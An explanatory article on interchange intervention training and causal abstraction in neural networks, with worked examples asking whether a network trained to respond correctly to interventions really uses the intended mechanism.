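# Does training a neural network to respond correctly to interventions show that it uses the intended mechanism?

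## Interventions inside neural networks and the question they raise

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Most of its methods examine a network after training, but some are applied during training. In interchange intervention training (IIT), researchers specify a computation they want the network to carry out. As the network trains, they change its internal values and reward it for responding as that computation would. Concept bottleneck models, a related family, have an intermediate layer of human-named quantities that a person can correct. Researchers have not settled what success at such training shows about the network's internal computation.

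### Networks as causal models

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes a new list on. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and each position in the list is called a neuron. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce a measure of error called the loss. After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations still depend on the input.

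*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced IIT, defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, a set of parents (the variables it directly depends on) and an equation that computes its value from theirs. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of adding three numbers x, y and z. One causal model of this task has an intermediate variable S = x + y and an output O = S + z. Another could add y and z first and x last. Both models give the correct sum for every input and differ only in the order of addition.

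A neural network is itself a large causal model. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two layers, and Y is the output. Each layer is the parent of the next, and the input fully determines the activations and the output.

An intervention sets one or more variables to chosen values and lets the rest of the computation run. With x = 1, y = 2 and z = 3, the first adding model has S = 3 and O = 6. Setting S to 9 overrides the equation for S but keeps the equation for O, so O = 9 + 3 = 12. In a network, the experimenter overwrites some activations partway through, and the later layers compute from the new values. Networks suit this kind of experiment unusually well because the experimenter can observe and overwrite every internal value, which is rarely possible with brains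 or economies.

### Interchange interventions and how to score them

An interchange intervention takes the replacement value from the network itself. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activations at some chosen place. Then the experimenter runs it on a second input, the base, puts the recorded activations in that same place, and reads off the output. (Many researchers call this activation patching.) For a model M, a base b, a source s and a set of variables V:

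IntInv(M, b, s, V) = the output of M on b when V takes the value it has in M's run on s

The operation works on both the small model and the network. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3), the source is (4, 5, 6), and the variable is S, the partial sum x + y. In the small model, replacing the base's 1 + 2 with the source's 4 + 5 gives an output of 9 + 3 = 12. A network that computes x + y as an intermediate step should also output 12 when the experimenter transplants the activations that hold this sum. An output of 6 would mean the transplant had no effect, and an output of 15 would suggest that the transplanted activations held the source's whole total.

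All this presupposes some idea of where in the network the partial sum sits. That idea is the alignment, a mapping that says which part of the network stands for which variable of the small, human-readable causal model (the high-level model from here on). Write Π(V) for the part of the network N aligned with the variable V of the high-level model H, and κ for the rule that turns the network's raw output into an answer, such as picking the class with the highest score. The test is then whether

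IntInv(H, b, s, V) = κ(IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)))

A high-level model is a causal abstraction of a network under a given alignment if matching interventions on the two always have matching effects. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) use this relation as the basis of a common theory for many interpretability methods.

Real networks rarely match the high-level model on every pair of inputs, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions on which the two give the same output. They usually estimate it from a random sample of pairs because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs.

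The 2022 paper gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives two inputs p and q, each 0 or 1, and should answer True only if both are 1. It has two neurons, h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q and h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q, and answers True when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1. That happens only for p = q = 1, where the sum is 1.05, so all four outputs are right. The high-level model copies p into a variable V₁ and q into V₂, then joins them with "and". The alignment pairs V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂. If the base input is p = 0, q = 1 and the source input is p = 1, q = 0, replacing the base's value of V₁ with the source's makes both variables 1, so the high-level model answers True. In the network, the same intervention combines h₁ = 0.45 from the source with h₂ = 0.5 from the base, and the sum is 0.95, so the network answers False. There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each of the two variables, and the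 network gives the wrong answer in six of those 32 interventions, for an accuracy of 81.25%. The network computes "and" correctly, but under this alignment the high-level model does not accurately describe how it does so.

### Fitting the mapping or fitting the network

A low score may mean that the network computes its answer in some other way, or that the experimenter looked in the wrong place. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* to address the second possibility. DAS keeps the network's weights and the high-level model fixed and learns a rotation of the activations, so that an intervention can swap values along any direction in activation space, not only in individual neurons. The paper illustrates this with another "and" network, whose weights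 mix the two inputs by a rotation of 20 degrees. Swapping the values of its neurons gives wrong answers, but after rotating the activations back by 20 degrees, each direction carries exactly one input and every swap gives the right answer. On a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation (both pairs equal, or both unequal), DAS found alignments with an accuracy of up to 100%, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%.

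In IIT, researchers choose the alignment in advance and train the network's weights until its outputs under interchange interventions match those of the high-level model. If the loss reaches zero over all pairs of inputs, the high-level model is provably a causal abstraction of the network. The objective looks almost the same as that of DAS, but DAS keeps the network fixed and fits the alignment to it. A high DAS score may therefore reveal structure that the network already had, while a high score after IIT describes structure that the training was designed to produce.

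### Concept bottleneck models

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) build the alignment into the architecture. A concept encoder g predicts a list of human-named concepts from the input x, and a label predictor f predicts the label from that list. The output is f(g(x)), so the input can affect the predicted label only through the concept values. One of their datasets has 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, serving as concepts. Training requires the species and attributes for each photograph, but at test time the model needs only the photograph.

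Suppose the encoder mistakes a black wing in deep shadow for a brown one, and the label predictor then names a brown-winged species. A person who can't identify the species may still see that the wing is black. In a concept intervention, that person replaces the model's wing-colour values with the right ones, and the label predictor runs again on the corrected list. Koh and colleagues change all the wing-colour attributes together because these describe a single property of the bird. On a second task, grading arthritis from knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

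Whether correcting a concept can change the label depends on the network's design. Many networks predict concepts on a side branch, alongside the label, so correcting a concept doesn't change the label. The intervention is also on the model, not on the bird or the patient. Koh and colleagues give the hypothetical example of knee swelling that accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve its arthritis grade, even though making a knee swell would not cause arthritis.

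### Why correct outputs and readable variables fall short

Checking a network's answers does not show how it computes them, because different computations can give the same answers, as the two ways of adding three numbers do. For the task with two pairs of objects, Geiger and colleagues wrote down three high-level models that all solve it perfectly, so no test of outputs can distinguish them. The first works out whether each pair is equal and then compares the results. The second works out only the first pair in advance. The third carries the identity of the first object forward and leaves all the comparisons to the final step. Interchange interventions in the network's first layer did distinguish the first model from the third. The best accuracy was near 100% for the first and about 50%, or chance, for the third.

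Researchers can look inside a network with less effort by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a variable off the activations. If the probe predicts part of speech, the number of objects in an image, or whether a statement is true, then information about that variable is present in the activations, but this does not show that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists inferring use from presence among the inappropriate uses of probing. It also raises the concern that a flexible enough probe may compute the variable itself from other information in the activations.

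The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues gives a clear counterexample, again using addition. A network receives i, j and k and has three neurons. The first holds i + j, the second holds i + j + k, and the third holds k. The output copies the second neuron. The outputs are all correct and a probe recovers i + j perfectly from the first neuron, but the network doesn't use that neuron to produce its answer. An interchange intervention on the first neuron shows this. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), the network still gives 6, while the high-level model gives 12.

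That network was constructed, but trained networks show the same gap. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count objects. In its final layers, a probe could read the count from the activations for a single object more than 90% of the time, but replacing those activations with ones from another image left the prediction unchanged. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, but the same kind of replacement could change the prediction from one object to two.

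Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to close nested brackets correctly. A probe could read the nesting depth from the activations. Removing the directions that carried depth had almost no effect on accuracy, whereas blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points. Further interventions showed that the same directions help steer that attention link, so the removal result does not show that the network ignores depth. Barez and colleagues also warn that behaviour can survive such a removal because the network holds a second copy of the information.

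The gap also appears in a larger model, but it is smaller. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model with about nine billion parameters, and split the activations into thousands of features. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's answer flipped 13 to 27% of the True/False answers. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Over five repetitions the averages were 10.5%, 5.9% and 1%, so the features that ranked high only for the probe had a weak effect on the answers, though a larger one than random features.

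Researchers turned to interventions because of results like these, since a probe can succeed on a variable that has no effect on the network's output. An interchange intervention succeeds only if changing the activations changes the output as the high-level model predicts.

### When the test becomes the training target

In all of these experiments, the network was trained in the ordinary way, and the intervention came afterwards as an independent check. Training on interventions removes that independence. For example, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) studies language models that learn to report on their own internal states. Ordinary fine-tuning led to "causal bypass", in which the reports do not properly depend on the internal signal they describe. Adding an intervention-based term to the loss removed most of the bypass for reports on neuron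 activations, but the bypass was measured by how the reports responded to interventions, which is the same kind of signal used in training. This raises the question of whether a good score is still evidence about the mechanism when the network has been trained to respond correctly to interventions.

The argument that this training shows a network uses the intended mechanism depends on what a mechanism is. Geiger and colleagues, in the paper that introduced IIT, hold that a network has a particular causal structure if it satisfies certain counterfactual statements about the effects of interventions, regardless of how it came to satisfy them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) takes a similar view of explanation in general, and *CAuSE* (2025) concludes that IIT makes a student network mirror its teacher's decision process internally, whereas ordinary imitation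 would copy only the outputs.

The argument for answering no is that a good score shows a match only on the interventions used in training and testing, and quite different internal mechanisms could produce the same match. DAS gives some reason for caution, even though it never changes the weights. It raised interchange intervention accuracy on random, untrained networks when their hidden layers were very large. In a language model, a perfect score for "this word entails that one" turned out to depend on separate representations of the two words. IIT can change every weight in the network, which leaves far more room for a solution that satisfies the loss without using the intended mechanism.

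## How interchange intervention training works and what it guarantees

An ordinary training example pairs an input with its correct answer. In IIT, an example has two inputs, a choice of which internal value to swap between them, and the high-level model's answer after the swap.

### A single training step

A picture puzzle from the paper in which Geiger and colleagues introduced IIT illustrates the steps. The network receives four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid and has to name one of them. The top-left digit is a pointer to the answer. If it is 0 to 3, the answer is the top-right digit. If it is 4 to 6, the answer is the bottom-left digit, and if it is 7 to 9, the bottom-right digit.

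The researchers first choose the high-level model. Here it has four intermediate variables, one for the digit in each position, and an output that follows the pointer. The model takes the correct digits as given and does not specify how to recognise a handwritten 7. None of this structure comes from the network. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) emphasises this point when it contrasts IIT with a method in which the learner must use the effects of interventions to work out what the parts of a network do.

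The next step is to fix the alignment. For this puzzle, Geiger and colleagues used ResNet18, a standard image network with 18 layers, and divided one of its early layers into quadrants, one for each digit. Each quadrant had to lie directly above its digit, and alignments closer to the output did not work. For another task, in which a network follows commands such as walking to a small red circle, they divided a list of 75 activations into three blocks of 25, one each for size, colour and shape. Nothing in the untrained network marks one block as the place for size, so if that block ends up holding size, it does so because of training.

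Suppose the sampled base input shows 2, 5, 8 and 1 (top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right), so its answer is 5, and the sampled source input shows 6, 3, 0 and 4, so its answer is 0. Swapping the pointer variable in the high-level model changes the base's pointer from 2 to 6 and leaves its other digits as they are, so the answer becomes the base's bottom-left digit, 8. The high-level model computes this counterfactual label, so no one has to annotate it. In this example the label differs from the answers to both inputs, so a network that ignores the swap or copies the source's answer gets it wrong.

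The program makes the same swap in the network, using the activations in the top-left quadrant, and the loss compares the network's output with the label 8.

The last step is backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating how a small change in each weight would change the loss. In IIT it runs back through two computations. Write a(s) for the aligned activations computed from the source, r(b) for the rest of that layer computed from the base, and g for the layers above, so that the network's output is g(a(s), r(b)). If L is the loss and θ stands for the weights, then

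∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂g)(∂g/∂θ) + (∂L/∂a)(∂a(s)/∂θ) + (∂L/∂r)(∂r(b)/∂θ)

The first term covers the layers above the swap. Below the swap, the calculation splits into two branches, one going down through the source's computation and the other through the base's. The same weights processed both inputs, so the lower weights receive two corrections, which are added together. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls the result a "Frankenstein" graph, stitched together from parts of different examples. The branch through the source matters because, if the program treated the transplanted activations as fixed numbers, the lower layers would get no correction for what they had put into the quadrant when they processed the source.

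IIT uses nearly the same training loop as DAS. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) show in *pyvene*, a software library for interventions, that IIT takes one extra line of code, which turns on gradients for the network's own weights.

Geiger and colleagues also use a "typed" version of IIT for the puzzle. All four intermediate variables hold a digit, so a digit from one position can replace a digit in another. For example, the program may copy the source's bottom-right quadrant into the base's top-left quadrant, which makes the source's bottom-right digit the new pointer. This rewards the network for storing digits in the same format at all four positions.

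### The loss

For one high-level variable V, with H the high-level model, N the network and Π(V) the aligned part of it, the IIT loss is

L_IIT = Σ over all b, s of Loss( IntInv(H, b, s, V), IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)) )

Each variable has its own sum. The comparison uses the network's raw scores and skips κ, the rule that turns scores into an answer, because picking the highest score is a discrete step that provides no useful gradient. In their experiments, Geiger and colleagues use cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. When the target is another network's behaviour rather than a definite label, the loss can compare two full probability distributions. *CAuSE* does this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another.

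Researchers normally add the ordinary task loss, which compares the network's output without any intervention to the correct answer y:

L = w_task · Σ over b of Loss( y_b, N(b) ) + w_IIT · L_IIT

In *INTERPBENCH*, a collection of small transformers trained to follow known algorithms, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) keep the task loss so that the network does not overfit to the interventions. A sum over all pairs would already include the task, provided the high-level model solves it. When base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so interchange intervention accuracy on those pairs is ordinary accuracy (Geiger and colleagues, 2025). But random sampling rarely pairs an input with itself, so the sampled pairs include few examples of the ordinary task.

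Both terms of the loss usually get a weight of 1, as in the language experiments by Geiger and colleagues and the work of Gupta and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues updated the network's parameters separately for each term because a single update on the sum worked less well. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) saw the same problem, but they found separate updates troubling because the network then alternates between several objectives instead of minimising a single one. They got the single update to work by shortening the optimiser's memory of past gradients.

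### What zero loss guarantees

Geiger and colleagues prove that if L_IIT is zero over all pairs of inputs, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network under the chosen alignment. The theorem requires that the loss function is never negative and that Loss(x, y) equals 0 only if x = κ(y), that is, only if the high-level model and the network give the same answer.

This holds because a sum of nonnegative terms can be zero only if every term is zero, so the loss is zero for every base b and source s. By the condition on the loss function, the high-level model and the network then give the same answer in every interchange intervention on V, which is the definition of causal abstraction.

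The proof is short because the loss is the definition rewritten as a quantity to minimise. The proof does not involve training, so the theorem applies equally to a network with hand-set weights. Nor does the theorem guarantee that training will reach zero loss.

Cross-entropy loss never reaches exactly zero, because the network would have to give the right answer a probability of exactly 1, and finite scores cannot produce that. The converse of the theorem is also false, since a high-level model can be a causal abstraction of a network whose loss is well above zero. Geiger and colleagues count this as an advantage. If the cross-entropy on a pair is below ln 2, about 0.693, the right answer has a probability above one half and must be the network's top choice. A loss below ln 2 on every pair is therefore enough for abstraction. A low average loss is not enough, because an average of 0.001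 over a million pairs adds up to 1,000, which could include more than 1,400 wrong answers with a loss of about 0.693 each.

So the guarantee depends on every pair, but in practice nobody trains on them all. In their experiment on natural language inference, where a network judges whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, Geiger and colleagues had 500,000 training examples, which make 250 billion ordered pairs. They trained on one million of these, or four in every million. They also didn't sample the pairs uniformly. For each of 50,000 bases, they drew 20 sources and tried to ensure that 10 of them would change the correct label. In the experiment with commands, the way they formed the pairs affected performance, and they left the reasons to future work.

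The guarantee also depends on the alignment, because it covers only the parts of the network that the researchers assigned to a variable, and only the activations that some input produces in those parts. The 2025 theory paper makes both limits explicit by putting every unassigned neuron in a separate group of "forgotten" variables and leaving the meaning of an aligned part undefined for activations that no input produces.

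Whether the abstraction holds also depends on the output map κ. If κ picks the highest-scoring answer, two outputs count as equal whenever they have the same top answer, regardless of the margin. The abstraction can therefore hold even if an internal value influences the network's confidence in ways that the high-level model does not represent.

Finally, the theorem deals with one intermediate variable at a time. Geiger and colleagues marginalize the others out, which means removing them from the high-level model and letting the output depend directly on whatever fed into them. For the picture puzzle, this gives four smaller models, each with the digit in one position as its only intermediate variable, and the theorem applies to each separately. This does not guarantee that the full model is an abstraction of the network. For example, a network aligned with a high-level model of three variables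 could store a copy of the entire input in each of the three aligned parts and compare the copies in its upper layers. If one copy differs from the other two, the upper layers compute the answer that the high-level model would give after swapping that one variable. If all three differ, they output a class at random. This network passes every test with a single swap but fails when two variables take their values from two different sources.

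Stricter definitions close this gap. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern call an abstraction strong if it allows every possible intervention on the high-level model. Geiger and colleagues build on their theory. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) defines interchange interventions on any number of separate groups of variables, each with its own source. The 2025 theory paper by Geiger and colleagues includes such a test for a network with hand-set weights that compares two pairs of shapes. With three shapes and four positions, there are 81 possible inputs. The network passes for all 81³ = 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources, as well as for the single swaps. This is easy to check with so few inputs, but each additional source multiplies the number of cases by the number of inputs.

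### The conjunction network, worked in full

In the "and" network described earlier, h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q stands for V₁, the copy of p, and h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q stands for V₂, the copy of q. The network answers True if its output, h₁ + h₂ − 1, is above zero. The four inputs produce these states:

| Input (p, q) | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
| (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False |
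| (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | False |

In 24 of the 32 possible interventions the high-level model answers False, and so does the network, because at least one hidden neuron is then at 0.05 or below and the output stays well under zero. The failures are all among the eight interventions for which the high-level model answers True:

| Swapped | Base | Source | h₁ | h₂ | Output before training | Output after one update |
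|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V₁ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| V₁ | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 |
| V₁ | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.18 |
| V₁ | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| V₂ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| V₂ | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 |
| V₂ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.18 |
| V₂ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.13 |

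The columns for h₁ and h₂ give the values before training. Six of the eight outputs are not above zero, which is why the score is 81.25%. Four of the six failures are exact ties. If the rule counted a tie as True, the same network would score 30 out of 32, or 93.75%, so the score can depend heavily on the output map.

The network fails because it relies on the small cross weights of 0.05. On the input (1, 1), the main weights add up to only 0.95, and the two cross weights raise the sum to 1.05. Swapping in a hidden value from an input where the other digit is 0 removes part of what the cross weights add.

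Geiger and colleagues then make one update with the base (0, 1), the source (1, 0) and V₁ as the swapped variable. The output is −0.05 and the label is True. The new weights they report match one step on the logistic loss, the two-answer form of cross-entropy, with a learning rate of 0.1. An output of −0.05 gives True a probability of 0.4875, which is 0.5125 below 1. Multiplying that gap by the learning rate gives a step of about 0.051. The bias rises by this amount, from −1 to −0.9488. So do the weight from p to h₁, from 0.45 to 0.5012, and the weight from q to h₂, from 0.5 to 0.5512. The two output weights rise from 1 to 1.0231 and 1.0256.

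With these weights, all eight outputs in the table are above zero. The highest output among the other 24 interventions is about −0.28, and the four ordinary inputs still get the right answers. The score is now 100%, so each of the two one-variable versions of the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. The zero-loss theorem doesn't apply here, because the loss is well above zero. On the training pair, the loss fell only from 0.718 to 0.631, but that was enough to bring it below the 0.693 mark.

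The cross weights are still exactly 0.05. In this update, h₁ came from the source, where q is 0, and h₂ came from the base, where p is 0. Both cross weights therefore had an input of zero, which makes their gradients zero. Each hidden neuron still depends slightly on the other input. After the update, h₁ is about 0.55 for (1, 1), 0.50 for (1, 0), 0.05 for (0, 1) and 0 for (0, 0), so h₁ alone is enough to recover both p and q. Transplanting h₁ from (1, 1) instead of (1, 0) raises the output by about 0.05, even though V₁ is 1 in both cases. This difference never pushes the output across zero. Training on all the pairs would shrink the cross weights, because the loss is lower without them, but the accuracy is already as high as it can be.

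### From training success to mechanism

The theorem and the example concern matching answers under interventions. To conclude from such matches that a trained network uses the high-level model's structure on ordinary inputs, we need five premises.

1. **Satisfying the counterfactuals is using the structure.** If the network responds to every relevant intervention as the high-level model does, there is no further fact about whether it "really" computes that way. This is the view of Geiger and colleagues.

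2. **The sampled pairs stand for all pairs.** The theorem requires a match on every pair, while training and testing cover a sample, sometimes a few pairs in a million and sometimes one that the researchers tilted towards swaps that matter.

3. **The result holds on new kinds of input.** Even a perfect match over all pairs from the training data leaves open what happens with inputs unlike them. Geiger and colleagues tested combinations that they had withheld from training, and the accuracy of networks trained with IIT ranged from nearly 100% to about 5%.

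4. **The aligned parts carry all the computation.** IIT never intervenes on neurons outside the alignment, as Gupta and colleagues stress, and those neurons may do some of the work. Their stricter version of IIT penalises the network for this.

5. **Intervened runs use the same computation as ordinary runs.** The update in the example trained the network on h₁ = 0.45 with h₂ = 0.50, a combination that none of the four inputs produces. It is not a natural state, meaning one that some ordinary input brings about without any intervention. In a larger network such a state might activate a hidden pathway, a route that ordinary inputs leave silent, and the score would then describe that route.

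In the conjunction network, four of these premises are easy to accept. The network has only four possible inputs and the check covered all 32 interventions, so sampling and new inputs raise no difficulty. The two aligned neurons make up the whole hidden layer. The output is the same weighted sum in every run, so there can be no hidden pathway. Accepting the remaining premise, about counterfactuals, means calling the trained network a complete success even though the cross weights leave a trace of q in h₁, because that trace never changes an answer. Someone who thinks h₁ should carry only p would reject that conclusion despite the score of 100%.

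## Whether passing intervention tests amounts to using a mechanism

The conjunction network may still use the intended structure even though h₁ contains a trace of q. That depends on what "using a structure" means, which is the subject of the first premise.

### The interventionist account

The idea that a network has a causal structure if the right counterfactuals hold comes from interventionist theories of causation, on which A causes B if intervening to change A would change B. In their 2022 paper on IIT, Geiger and colleagues conclude from this idea that causal abstraction reveals how a network actually produces its behaviour, not just how it might, and that a high-level model that abstracts a network is a faithful interpretation of it. When the match is only partial, they think higher interchange intervention accuracy gives researchers more justification for reasoning about the high-level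 model in place of the network.

In their 2025 theory paper, Geiger and colleagues explain why such a standard is needed. In one sense, researchers already know every causal fact about a network, because they can read off all its weights and activations, but they lack a description that a person can follow. Any such description leaves things out, so researchers need a way to tell a faithful simplification from a "just-so" story that has nothing to do with the network's internals.

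In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard extend the account to any physical system, including a brain. They let the investigator first redescribe the system's variables, for example by rotating the activations, and then group the new variables into larger ones. A system implements an algorithm if, after these two steps, matching interventions on the system and the algorithm have matching effects. The definition depends on which class of redescriptions is permitted, and they do not settle which class is right.

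Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the difficulty with a circuit that computes whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, meaning that both pairs are equal or both are unequal. One part of the circuit computes whether the first pair is equal, but no other part uses the result. Another part computes the final answer directly from all four objects. If we define a new variable that is true when these two parts have the same value, it is true exactly when the second pair is equal. With this variable, the circuit has both intermediate variables of the algorithm that evaluates each pair separately, and every intervention on that algorithm has a counterpart in the circuit. The counterparts are elaborate. To change the result for the first pair, the experimenter also has to replace the function that computes the final answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the circuit implements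 the algorithm if such redescriptions are allowed, and they grant that many people would deny that it does.

IIT is stricter than this, because it overwrites activations and leaves all the functions unchanged. Overwriting the idle part of the circuit would change nothing, so the circuit would fail the test.

There is also some disagreement about which counterfactuals have to hold. In a comparison of testing methods on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Erik points out that interchange intervention accuracy checks only final outputs, while full causal abstraction also compares the intermediate variables after each intervention. If a network and a high-level model both give the same constant output, the high-level model can contain any circuits and still get 100% accuracy. Erik calls these "hallucinated circuits" and suggests that preferring simpler explanations might exclude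 them, though perhaps not all of them.

### One network, several mechanisms

The same network can satisfy the counterfactuals of more than one high-level model. For example, a network might hold x, y and z in three neurons and add all three in a single step. One high-level model computes the partial sum S = x + y first, and S can be aligned with the first two neurons together. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), the swap puts 4, 5 and 3 in the neurons, and the output is 12, which matches the model's 9 + 3. A rival model adds y and z first, and its partial sum can be aligned with the last two neurons. The swap then puts 1, 5 and 6 in the neurons, and the output is again 12, which matches the rival model's 1 + 11. Both models pass for every choice of base and source, although the network computes neither partial sum.

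An interventionist can accept both descriptions as true simplifications. Each ignores how a partial sum divides between its two addends, and nothing later in the network depends on that. But then the question of which mechanism the network uses has no single answer, and a perfect score for one order of addition is not evidence against the other.

This is a general problem. Méloux and colleagues showed that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that even a given pair of models can have more than one alignment. In IIT, the researchers choose one high-level model and one alignment, so success supports that description without ruling out others.

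### A theorem that aligns any network with any algorithm

How bad can this get? Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment may use any reversible mapping of the activations, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences and digital images can.
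- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the assumption of different activations for different inputs holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. They also checked 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network and found that no two produced the same activations.

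The proof constructs the mapping in two stages. The first assigns new coordinates to the states that ordinary inputs produce, chosen so that no two states share a value in any coordinate. Any single coordinate is then enough to identify the state and so determine the value of every variable in the algorithm.

The other stage handles interventions, which combine coordinates from different inputs. No ordinary input produces such a combination, so the mapping is still free to assign it any activations that are not already taken. The combination determines the algorithm's answer, and the mapping assigns it activations that make the network give that answer. Suitable activations never run out, because there are only countably many combinations but a continuum of suitable activations. The mapping is in effect a huge lookup table that carries out the computation the algorithm is supposed to describe.

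A mapping that exists may still be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. To learn the mapping, they trained a reversible neural network on a million interventions in the middle layer of each model.

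With this mapping, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on randomly initialized models of every size. These models cannot do the task, and even after full training only the two larger sizes could. The result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. It is possible because almost every test combines two different sentences, and in those tests the mapping determines the state from which the model continues. The model's own answer to an unaltered sentence therefore has little effect on the score.

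Some algorithms still scored poorly. On the task with two pairs of objects, the algorithm that carries forward the identity of the first object stayed near 50%, or chance, even with the reversible network. Accuracy on the training examples themselves did not exceed 55% when there were 1.28 million of them, but it rose above 99% when there were only 1,000. Sutter and colleagues infer that the reversible network was too small to represent the complicated mapping that the proof describes. The high accuracy on 1,000 examples looks like memorisation, since the network could not fit the larger set.

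### Restricting the mapping to linear ones

One remedy is to allow only linear mappings, such as the rotations in DAS. This excludes the lookup table, which is highly nonlinear. Some evidence suggests that linear mappings follow what a network has learned. The largest Pythia model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps, and the linear mapping's accuracy rose along with the model's. An eight-layer reversible network used as the mapping was nearly perfect from the start, so its accuracy did not show when the model learned the task.

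A linear search assumes that networks store variables linearly, and it will miss any that are stored nonlinearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly, but they knew of no nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained large language model, so a linear search may miss little in practice. Sutter and colleagues are more troubled by the assumption. They lean towards it in the Pythia experiment but say they cannot formally justify it. They also found that a linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that linear mappings can also learn part of the task.

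Linear mappings can also find structure that isn't there. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Suppose this neuron is at −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", while a separate number direction in the activations is at −1 for both because both are singular. The model uses a plural verb if the number direction rises above 0. Taking the value along the diagonal between the neuron and the number direction from "woman" and putting it into a sentence about a man adds 3 to each of them. The number direction goes from −1 to 2, and the verb becomes plural. The intervention makes gender appear to control the verb, even though the model never uses its gender neuron.

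They call such a combination a parasite feature, and they found a more worrying one in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Earlier work had proposed that the model tracks whether to carry a one. Rotations failed to locate this variable, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping located it and could raise or lower the answer by 10. When the researchers deleted the two dimensions the mapping had found, accuracy fell only to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't need those dimensions, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a deletion. The same mapping method could also use the carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which doesn't correspond to carrying a one.

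Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. Their theorem covers invertible linear mappings in general, and a version with stricter assumptions covers rotations.

### Requiring the mapping to generalize

A lookup table should fail on entries it doesn't contain, so Sutter and colleagues fitted the mapping on one set of names and evaluated it on another. They could no longer find a working alignment for the random 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the reversible network still scored perfectly and the linear mapping scored fairly high. Unlike the original evaluation, this test distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not.

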